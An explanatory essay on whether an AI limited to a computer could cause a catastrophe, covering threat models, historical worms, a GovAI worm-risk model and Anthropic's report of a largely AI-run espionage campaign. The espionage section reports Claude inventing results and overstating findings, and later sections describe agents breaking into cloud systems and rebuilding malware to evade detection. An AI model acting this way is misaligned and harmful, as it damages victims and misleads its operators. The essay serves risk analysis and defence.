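# Can an AI that can do only what a person at a computer can do cause a catastrophe?

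## The argument from the computer interface and the reply to it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean software that can handle many kinds of task in many settings, from writing code to answering medical questions. Most of it has no body. A model produces text, and other programs turn that text into messages, web searches or commands on a computer. One argument about the dangers of such systems is that an AI that can act only through a computer and the internet can do no more harm than a person at a computer could, and civilisation has survived decades of people using computers. The counter-argument is that an AI can work much faster than a person, draw on more fields of knowledge and run as many copies at once, so comparing it with one person sets the limit far too low.

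The dispute is about what such an AI could do. Whether it would ever want to do harm is a separate question. A criminal might order it to do harm, or training might go wrong and give it a harmful aim of its own, but it would have the same computer and network in either case, so the same harm would be possible.

### What a computer-only AI is

A computer-only AI is a general-purpose AI that can act on the world only through a computer with an internet connection. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a test for one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. The system must be pure software and able to do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". Karnofsky, too, leaves motive aside and asks only what would happen if such systems set out to defeat humanity.

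A person working remotely can affect the physical world through a computer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes an AI with every interface available to such a person, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It can use these to order materials, give people directions, supervise experiments, and operate any robot or laboratory machine that already takes commands from a computer. He writes that the computers used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, which are separately running copies that share the same parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Each instance could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or the software it uses might slow it down.

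Each copy of the AI Karnofsky describes is about as capable as a person, while Amodei's is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. An argument that works for Karnofsky's weaker system needs fewer assumptions and also applies to Amodei's.

### Catastrophe and extinction

"Catastrophe" is a vague word, but California's Senate Bill 53 sets numerical thresholds for it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as the first law in the United States on the safety of the most advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome: in a single incident, an advanced model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more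 than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property can be intangible, so the loss need not be physical.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

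The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary, and an earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. But it has some standing outside California, since the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Here, a catastrophe means a single event that causes mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

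A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Skeptic magazine, calls a risk existential if it threatens to end intelligent life that began on Earth, or to ruin its future potential permanently and drastically. Karnofsky's "defeat", in which everyone is dead, enslaved or forcibly contained, is close to this. More than eight billion people are alive, so everyone's death would be about 160 million times the Californian casualty threshold. The research organisation RAND has separately studied whether AI could exterminate humanity. Much of the sceptical writing on AI risk is about extinction, but a good argument that AI cannot exterminate humanity may have no bearing on whether it can cause a catastrophe.

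### The floor and the ceiling

The human baseline is the worst harm that one person or a small team could do using only computers. The argument from the interface makes two claims that need separate support. The floor is the claim that a general AI can at least match this baseline, and the ceiling is the claim that it cannot exceed it.

An AI that passes Karnofsky's test can by definition do the worst things people do remotely, since the test covers everything people do remotely. Whether any real model can do them is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged", meaning that a system may manage a hard task and fail a simpler one. Such failures matter in long operations, because an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will get through twenty steps in a row only about 36% of the time, unless it can notice a failure and try again.

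The economist Noah Smith came close to stating the ceiling in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a post about that year's chatbots. For each harm he considered, Smith argued that people could cause it without a chatbot. If a chatbot taught terrorists to make a weapon, it must have picked up the method from published text, so a determined literature search would have found it too. The chatbot might let the terrorists work twice as fast, but Smith doubted that this would affect existential risk. And if a chatbot could pay or persuade someone to release a weapon, Smith reasoned, some zealot or despot would eventually do the same.

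California's law partly reflects this reasoning. It excludes risks from information that anyone could get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. It makes no such exception for cyberattacks. The law covers break-ins by an unsupervised AI if they do enough damage, even though human hackers break into computers every day.

Smith is right that a person with the same machine could in principle send anything a computer-only AI sends. The interface therefore limits the kinds of action available, but not how many actions happen in an hour, how soon they happen, or whether anyone thinks of the right ones.

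A chess program and a person have the same legal moves, but the program can play far better. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), puts the strongest chess programs at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and the strongest people at about 2,800. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of 700 points gives the person an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or fewer than two points in a hundred games. Computer crime is much messier than chess, so the size of that gap does not carry over, but finding the right move is a large part of the work there too. An exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not permit, may be short enough to type in a few minutes, but somebody has to find the flaw first.

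"Could do in principle" also leaves out time, and harm depends on time, because owners repair their software, banks freeze accounts and investigators trace intruders. Take an invented case. An intrusion needs 2,000 hours of skilled work, about a working year for one person, plus 40 hours of waiting for the victim's machines to respond. The victim will replace the faulty software in a month. One person runs out of time. If h is the hours of work, w the hours of waiting, n the number of copies and s their speed relative to a person, then the job takes

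T = w + h / (n × s)

provided the work divides evenly. Twenty copies at ten times human speed need 40 + 2,000/200 = 50 hours, and they are finished within three days. Real work never divides so neatly, so the formula flatters the AI. It also shows where speed stops helping: a billion copies would still need the 40 hours.

A defender of the ceiling can answer that 200 hired experts could have done the same job. That is true, but it changes the comparison from a small team to a sizeable organisation. The defender can go on enlarging the human side, to an intelligence service or to every skilled person on Earth working together online. Each enlargement makes the ceiling easier to defend but less reassuring. Karnofsky illustrates this by imagining a planet of highly skilled people, with a population that rivals ours and is growing fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.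 Karnofsky thinks we should be worried even though each of them can do no more than a person at a computer.

### What speed, knowledge and copies change

A faster AI can finish longer jobs before someone notices. Smith may well be right that doubling the speed makes no difference, but at 100 times human speed, Amodei's upper figure, the 2,000 hours of work would take 20. People already get some of this speed from ordinary programs such as worms, which spread from computer to computer without anyone's help. An AI's speed therefore matters most for steps that no program did before, such as reading unfamiliar code, choosing the next target or answering a suspicious email. It matters least when the AI has to wait for something outside the computer. In a reply to a reader's comment on Understanding AI, Lee granted that a million AIs at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much sooner than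 a human team, but pointed out that somebody would still have to build and test it.

Finding the right action depends partly on knowledge. Another reader in that thread guessed that a person needs about ten years to reach the frontier of one narrow field, and that a mind at the written frontier of every field at once would probably have many new ideas, because academic disciplines share so little with each other. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* likewise lists memory of all public data, along with speed, as advantages an AI could have without any superhuman feat of invention or persuasion. Lee answered that much useful information is scattered across companies and industries, and that some of it is tacit knowledge, which workers gain by practice and could not put into words even if asked, so reading more would not supply it.

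Running many copies of an AI gets more done at once and avoids the need to recruit people. A person who wants a thousand accomplices has to find them, pay them and trust them not to talk. With enough computing power, one working model can be started as a thousand copies, and Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies for the first human-level system. Jacob Steinhardt, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, expects parallel copies to learn quickly by sharing information, so that all of them can soon use what one discovers. A reader's comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* goes further and predicts that copies would work together more coherently than any corporation. That prediction is a guess, however, and copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so a trap that catches one may catch the rest.

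### Whether many fast copies are still "human-level"

Those who argue this way often call the AI "human-level". *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a forum post, guesses that a roughly human-level AI could kill everyone if it took over its own servers and ran many fast copies of itself. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as broadly capable as a person.) One commenter objected that this was no longer a human-level AI, because something equal to all of humanity put together, with perfect coordination, "is literally a superintelligence". The commenter also wrote that the post assumed high speed without argument, when the first machines with human intelligence might run fifty times slower than people for a few decades.

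The commenter has a point about the term "human-level", which describes the skill of one copy at one task. Someone who calls an AI "merely human-level" and then assumes a million copies running a hundred times faster is no longer making a modest assumption. The term doesn't even give a single measure of one copy's skill across tasks. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* predicts that advanced systems will be far better than people at some tasks, even if they are worse at others.

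But calling such a system superintelligent doesn't reduce the harm it could do. If ordinary skill multiplied by speed and number amounts to superintelligence, the owner of a human-level AI can reach it by buying more computers. The objection's point about slowness is more useful because it is about facts. Language models turned out to write much faster than people do. Still, speed and number depend on hardware and money, not on what we call the AI. How well one copy does a task, how fast it runs and how many can run are separate quantities, and each needs its own evidence.

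### Software without arms and legs

Some sceptics hold that software without arms and legs cannot threaten humanity, however fast it runs. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a forum essay written against this view, describes it as common among people new to the subject. Blair Fix, a political economist, gives a blunt version of it in *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023), published on Economics from the Top Down. Fix argues that living things evolved over billions of years to feed, repair and reproduce themselves, whereas a server farm relies on people for power and repairs and would last a few seconds without them. Because an AI lacks a body that sustains and copies itself, Fix puts its existential risk at "precisely zero" and says that people could unplug a bot that went rogue.

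Lee makes a more careful argument, accepting that computers may one day match or exceed people at thinking but asking where an AI would get manpower and materials. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, but building one took tens of thousands of people, billions of dollars and six years, and President Truman decided how to use it. Lee argues that an AI with an idea for a new weapon would be in Szilard's position, and would find it harder to recruit helpers because people trust old friends and people they have met in person. If the AI did somehow kill everyone, the internet would soon fail without repair crews, and the AI would fail with it.

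Amodei replies that people already do many things for people they have never met. Karnofsky adds that AIs could make money, recruit allies by promises or threats, and operate machines remotely. He concedes that the off switch would be an obstacle for hostile AIs but doubts that it would stop a large population of them. The off switch works only if someone knows which machines to switch off and gets to them in time.

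The point about repair crews is limited because it depends on motive. An AI that wants to keep running has a reason to spare its maintainers, but an AI indifferent to its own survival has no such reason, and neither does a person who orders the attack. The point hardly counts against the risk of catastrophe, as opposed to extinction or lasting rule over humanity, because an attack has to work only once.

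Lee's practical advice to run safety-critical equipment on physically separate networks, with human workers in control on site, points to a sounder limit. What a computer-only AI can do depends on what people have connected to the internet and what they will do for a stranger who writes to them. That limit is real, but it can change. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from 2026, Smith admits to having missed in 2023 that language models would write code and carry out programming work from start to finish, as well as talk. Smith notes that almost all farm machinery in the developed world runs on software, so an AI could in principle starve people by disabling it. Smith still expects AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world for years to come.

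Lee also tried to estimate the size of the danger. An expert Lee consulted named the three most important hacks of physical facilities in the previous 15 years, including one in 2015 that cut off power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. Lee judged that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not an existential threat. This argument is persuasive about extinction but much less so about catastrophe. Total harm would rise a thousandfold, and a tenfold increase in damage matters far more when the original attack was large, and worms written without AI have already done billions of dollars in damage.

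## Computer worms written by people

Whoever releases a worm acts entirely through a computer, so past worms are good evidence of the human baseline.

### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had published a patch to repair the flaw about six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues tracked the outbreak by recording the traffic that reached several blocks of internet addresses, including an otherwise unused network.

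In the first minute, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. At that rate, going from one infected machine to 75,000 would take about 16 doublings, or roughly two minutes and twenty seconds. Slammer's spread slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had clogged the networks it was using, but it still reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The number of machines infected by Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes.

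Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. It carried no payload, the part of a malicious program that does the intended harm, but its flood of network traffic led airlines to cancel flights and made cash machines fail. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the emergency-call service in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals.

Within an hour, which was quick for the time, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could, faster than any person could have responded.

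Nobody knows who wrote the Slammer worm. *Slammer Worm Dissection* judges the author's programming skill to be decent but unremarkable. The worm was 376 bytes long, shorter than most emails, and contained two mistakes that kept any single copy from ever trying to infect large parts of the internet. It also could have spread much faster. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated a version that started with a list of all the vulnerable machines, and it reached 95% of a million of them in 510 milliseconds.

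### WannaCry, NotPetya and Stuxnet

Two worms in 2017 destroyed data as well as disrupting networks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest account of their costs.

Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it by 2012 and spied with it for at least five years. A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. The NSA had already warned Microsoft, which had released a patch a month earlier.

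On 12 May 2017, North Korean hackers released the WannaCry worm, which encrypted the files on about 230,000 machines in seven hours and demanded a ransom. A security researcher noticed that every copy of the worm checked whether the same nonsense web address was live, and stopped encrypting if it was. The researcher registered the address for a small fee, and most of the damage stopped. The ransom accounts received only about $250,000.

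NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian attackers planted it in accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a ruse, because nobody could recover the files. A Ukrainian official said the worm wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair. It also reached foreign companies with offices in Ukraine and many companies in Russia. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but was saved by a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline just before the attack.

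Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

The United States and Israel used an earlier worm, Stuxnet, to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at an Iranian nuclear plant, which may have delayed enrichment by several months. Published estimates put the cost of writing the worm at $3 million to $20 million, but the whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion because it also needed spies and a set of mock centrifuges to test the worm on. Stuxnet proves that code can wreck machinery, but it is poor evidence that someone with only a computer could do the same.

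States were behind all three of these attacks, so they may not belong in a baseline for one person or a small team. But the work may have been done by only a few people. The United States has indicted three North Koreans over WannaCry, though more may have taken part. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and if there were between one and five of them, the exploit cost between $180,000 and $910,000 to make. A small team could probably have written WannaCry, but only after someone else had made the hardest part, the EternalBlue exploit.

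Lone hackers caused very large outbreaks when computers were easier to infect. ILOVEYOU, an email worm that corrupted documents, reached about 50 million machines in 2000. By one estimate, it took one person two weeks to create. Lone hackers released worms regularly from 1998 to 2005, but stopped after Microsoft and others improved their patching and email filters.

### How much the worms cost

Nobody keeps full accounts of what a worm costs, so every figure is an estimate. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only one they found that explains its method. Crosignani's team added up the losses reported by eight large companies, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the profits of those companies' customers with the profits of similar firms that had no link to a victim, and found that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion,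 for a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

This estimate could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to rivals or happened a few months later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder method takes the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, divides that loss by the number of infected machines, and raises the cost per machine for richer countries in proportion to their income. It yields only $2.6 billion.

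The estimate of WannaCry's cost is even less reliable. Halstead and Righetti's upper bound of $4 billion assumes that each infection cost as much as one of NotPetya's, about $17,000. They got their lower figure of $1 billion by extrapolating from the losses of English hospitals to the whole world, and they say they have little confidence in it.

Damage estimates for older worms are nearly useless. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Most such numbers came from consultancies that did not publish their methods and may have gained from making the threat look large.

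Even the lowest estimate of NotPetya's cost is above $2 billion. A team of people using computers can therefore cause enough damage to pass a billion-dollar threshold like the one in California's law, at least if lost business counts as damage and the team has an exploit as good as EternalBlue.

### Worst cases

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both helped to measure Slammer, estimated how much damage the worst plausible worm could do to the United States. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes their scenario, in which a hostile state's experienced programmers spend months on a worm that infects 50 million Windows computers and wipes their disks. Weaver and Paxson put the direct damage at $50 billion or more, about $1,000 per computer, and at over $100 billion on slightly harsher assumptions. They counted lost productivity, repairs,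 lost data and ruined equipment, but left out knock-on losses and any harm to critical infrastructure. A third researcher, Stuart Staniford, took his name off the paper because he thought the estimate was too low.

Halstead and Righetti ask instead how bad the worms of 2017 would have been with a few changes. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours when the researcher registered the web address. Had they gone on doubling for another t hours, the number of infected machines would have been

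N = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

With eight more hours, the worm would have reached about 24 million machines and, at a constant cost per machine, caused $210 billion in damage. After thirteen hours it would have run out of vulnerable machines, at around 400 million, with damage of $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti do not believe the larger figures. Owners would have disconnected their computers, and the worm would have spread more slowly as more of the machines it found were already infected. Damage would also have grown more slowly than infections, because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail.

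Halstead and Righetti's other methods give costs from $25 billion to $408 billion. The highest figure assumes that the whole world lost 0.5% of its GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did. The lowest is for replacing 5% of the world's computers, although the inputs they list, 100 million computers at $500 each, multiply to $50 billion. Scenarios that the insurer Lloyd's published in 2019, with tens of millions of infected computers, fall in between, at $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have cost on the order of $100 billion. Defences have improved since then, and Halstead and Righetti treat $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm released today.

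Firms might have spent some of this money on repairs anyway, but repairs are a small part of the total. Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a post on a mailing list for network operators, pointed out that some people rebuild their Windows computers several times a year, so a worm that forces them to do it once more might not add much to their costs. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, however, cleaning up the computers accounts for only $8 billion of the $85 billion, and most of the rest is lost business.

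A small team probably could not cause these worst cases. Weaver and Paxson assumed an attacker with a state's resources because they expected a terrorist group to have fewer previously unknown flaws to exploit and less opportunity to test its worm.

### Copies that cannot adapt

People with computers have thus been able to release programs that run at machine speed and copy themselves in large numbers for decades. But these programs could not deal with anything their programmers had not foreseen. Slammer's copies all contained the same programming mistakes and could not correct them. WannaCry's copies all checked the same web address, so one cheap registration of that address disabled nearly all of them. Conficker, a worm from 2008, changed its code after release, but it could not study an unfamiliar machine and work out a new way in.

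An AI agent can adapt to some obstacles. When a command fails, it can read the error message, inspect the machine and try something else, and a thousand copies can each do this on a different machine. The argument from the interface is weakest here, because a person at a computer can adapt or can release a program that copies itself, but until recently could not release a program that did both.

Slammer's 376 bytes could run on any machine they infected. A worm that carried a capable language model so that it could adapt, however, would take up many millions of times as much space and need powerful hardware, so it could not double every 8.5 seconds by copying itself to whatever computers it found. The model could instead stay on a few large machines and write ordinary worms there, releasing a new one whenever defenders stopped the last. Halstead and Righetti mention worms that rewrite themselves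 to get past defences, but leave them out of their estimates. They study a simpler danger, in which a person uses AI to help write a worm that does not change as it spreads.

### How much AI could add

They consider the hardest part of making such a worm to be what they call an elite exploit. It must require no action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely, give at least administrator control of the machine, and work on more than 10 million systems.

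Elite exploits are rare, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. If the tens of thousands of professional hackers could make them, the supply would grow and the price would collapse. History also suggests that elite exploits are rare, since the only two major worms since 2009 came out within three months of the Shadow Brokers' leak.

But an exploit does not seem to be enough on its own. After EternalBlue leaked on 14 April 2017, anyone could download it, and many hobbyists presumably wanted to use it, yet no lone hacker turned it into a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most owners had installed the patch. Even the North Koreans made many errors in WannaCry's code. A worm might also do similar harm without an elite exploit, for example by combining several weaker ones.

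Halstead and Righetti's model divides possible attackers into five classes. For each class, it multiplies the chance that an attacker could launch a data-destroying worm by the chance that at least one attacker in the class would be willing to. The model splits ability into making the exploit and doing everything else. The table gives median estimates, in per cent, from Halstead and Righetti, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

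| Attacker (estimated number in the world) | At least one is willing, within a year: authors / experts / superforecasters | Can make an elite exploit in a year: authors / experts / superforecasters | Can do the rest in a year: authors / experts / superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist (about 1 million) | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Professional hacker working alone (10,000 to 100,000) | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
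| Team of 10 experienced hackers (100 to 1,000) | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| State team of 100 (10 to 50) | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
| State team of 1,000 (about 5) | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

The people most willing to release a worm cannot make the exploit it needs, and the states that can make one usually have better uses for it. There is much less agreement about the groups in between, with estimates of their willingness to release a worm ranging from 4% to 90%.

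If p is the yearly chance of an attack from one class, the chance of at least one attack from any of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

A worm would do somewhere between $1 billion and $150 billion in damage. Multiplying that figure by P gives the expected damage from the first major attack of the year.

The model then adds AI. In the scenario, a study finds that access to the best AI models lets 25% of professional hackers working alone develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. These AI models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and they have no safeguards against misuse.

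The authors' medians put the yearly chance of an attack from that one class today at 0.001 × 0.08 × 0.85, or less than one in ten thousand. Changing the first number to 0.25 raises the chance to 1.7%. If the AI can also do the rest of the work, so that 0.08 becomes 1, the chance is 21%. Much therefore depends on whether a model that can write exploits can also write the rest of a worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, since both tasks draw on general coding ability. Even 21% may be too low, because a quarter of these hackers succeed in the scenario, and with thousands of newly capable people, the chance that at least one is willing is higher than the product implies. The authors acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

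Across all five classes, the model implies that AI of this kind would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The uncertainty is large, with 90% intervals that span a factor of ten to a hundred.

A survey that GovAI ran with the Forecasting Research Institute offers a partial check. It had 21 respondents in the summer of 2025 and 17 the following winter, and only four of the 17 were cybersecurity experts. The organisers chose the experts because they were easy to reach, and some of the experts had commented on drafts of the study. In the first round, respondents estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median expert's estimate was 41% assuming the AI scenario, 3.5 times the estimate without it, and the median superforecaster's was 15%, a threefold rise. The scenario raised the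 experts' estimate of expected damage from all such worms that year from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the superforecasters' estimate from $10 billion to $33 billion.

The respondents' starting figures are hard to believe, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. Two major worms between 2009 and 2025 caused damage averaging roughly $1 billion a year, about a tenth of what the respondents expected even without better AI. The ratios of expected damage with better AI to expected damage without it are more useful, because someone who overestimates both may still be right about how much AI would increase the damage. These ratios are fairly similar, between two and five, though there were so few respondents that a few different answers could have changed them.

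### From finding flaws to exploiting them

When the survey took place, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but bad at turning them into exploits. This was still true of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. When Anthropic asked it to write exploits for the Firefox flaws, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and both exploits worked only against a test version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections.

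Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, wrote working exploits for the same flaws 181 times. It found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In another test it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed Windows flaws, and had the first one ready 31 minutes after the patch came out.

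No single exploit from these tests met all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest gave complete control of a machine with no action by its user, but it worked on FreeBSD, which runs only a small share of the world's servers. The results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas the scenario is about moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the scenario has not yet happened, but that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, might be enough to cause it.

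The survey's respondents had expected this to take longer. The study's summary gives the median forecast for the scenario as 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. All these forecasts were made before Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative.

### Attackers and defenders

A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders and help write the patches. Defenders can also search a program for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Halstead and Righetti expect this to start helping within six to twelve months of a new model's release, as AI-checked software replaces older versions. A large attack would probably speed up these improvements, just as the worms of the early 2000s pushed Microsoft into regular patching.

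The weak point in defending against worms is getting patches installed. Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all used flaws that Microsoft had patched about six, two and three and a half months earlier, respectively. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Users have since become quicker, and Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of installations for widely used software now happen within two weeks to three months. AI does little to shorten that delay, but it can greatly shorten the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw once the patch has revealed it. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk from worms for the first few months, but find the longer-term effect unclear.

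This is why it matters who gets a model first. The survey asked about two policies: keeping a model behind a company's own safeguards, and giving trusted defenders an unrestricted version four months before an open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, because a capable group could bypass them or steal the model. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time to fix every vulnerability the model found.

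## Speed: an espionage campaign run mostly by an AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using software that could read an error message and try something else, which none of the worms of 2003 or 2017 could do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers tried to break into about 30 organisations with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's AI model Claude write and run programs. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and believes this was the first documented large cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

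### How people and the AI divided the work

The hackers chose the targets and built a framework around Claude that split each attack into small jobs for several agents. Once an operator had entered a target, the agents mapped its systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit one. In one example from Anthropic, the AI's part of a break-in took one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agents spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by their value to a spy, and a person spent five to 20 minutes approving what to take. The agents also kept notes on everything they did, so a new operator could take over. The group apparently passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying.

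Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. "Campaign" seems to mean the attack on one target, since operators began each campaign by entering a target. If so, 30 complete attacks would have needed only 120 to 180 critical decisions by people.

At its peak the AI made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Anthropic's page first said "thousands of requests per second", and many reports still repeat this, although the company corrected it the next day. Ordinary scanning programs can reach even the incorrect rate. The campaign was new because software also read the replies and decided what to try next.

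### Few break-ins and some invented results

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and "secret" information that was already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nearly all the hacking tools were standard open-source ones.

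Outside experts were sceptical. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get so much work out of a model that refused requests or produced nonsense for everyone else. Other researchers compared the AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has automated parts of the work for decades without making attacks much more severe. The article also raises the possibility that the hackers would have got into more places by doing more of the work themselves.

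The group might have succeeded more often per target without the AI. But if the AI does 80 to 90% of the work, the same people have time for five to ten times as many targets. They succeed against more targets in total unless their success rate falls to between a fifth and a tenth of its level without the AI. Nobody outside the group knows that rate, and Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, which is a rough way to measure it.

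Tentler's doubt looks weaker a year later. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found the same way of working among every class of attacker Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic is again reporting its own findings, and it picked the most notable cases, but British and American agencies have since described similar attacks.

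### When speed changes the outcome

Suppose a company needs 24 hours to notice an intruder and lock the stolen accounts. A human team that needs five days to reach the customer database will fail, but an AI that works ten times faster will reach it in 12 hours. Doubling the AI's speed would only save the attacker some computing time. If the company took a month to notice, the human team would have succeeded too. Speed changes the outcome only when it makes an attacker who was slower than the defender faster than the defender, and otherwise it just saves labour.

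In the 2025 campaign, the AI probably just saved the attackers labour. Spies want to stay inside a network for months, so getting in within an afternoon rather than a week matters little to them, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the victims would have stopped a slower intruder. The volume of activity may even have hurt the group, because the sustained attack eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

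Hours matter more to thieves, who may need access to the data only once. Anthropic's 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One intruder started with a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, and gained full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop the three-hour takeover.

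Attackers who write malicious programs are in a similar race with the makers of security products that detect them. Getting round a new detection used to take attackers days of work. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose agents watched for new detections and rebuilt any detected program until the security product no longer recognised it. Anthropic says a capable attacker could now, in theory, get round new detections faster than defenders can develop and install them.

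### Amdahl's law and waiting time

Some steps of an attack take as long as they take, however fast the attacker thinks. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a fraction f of the original time is waiting, and everything else becomes k times faster, then the whole job becomes S times faster, where

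S = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

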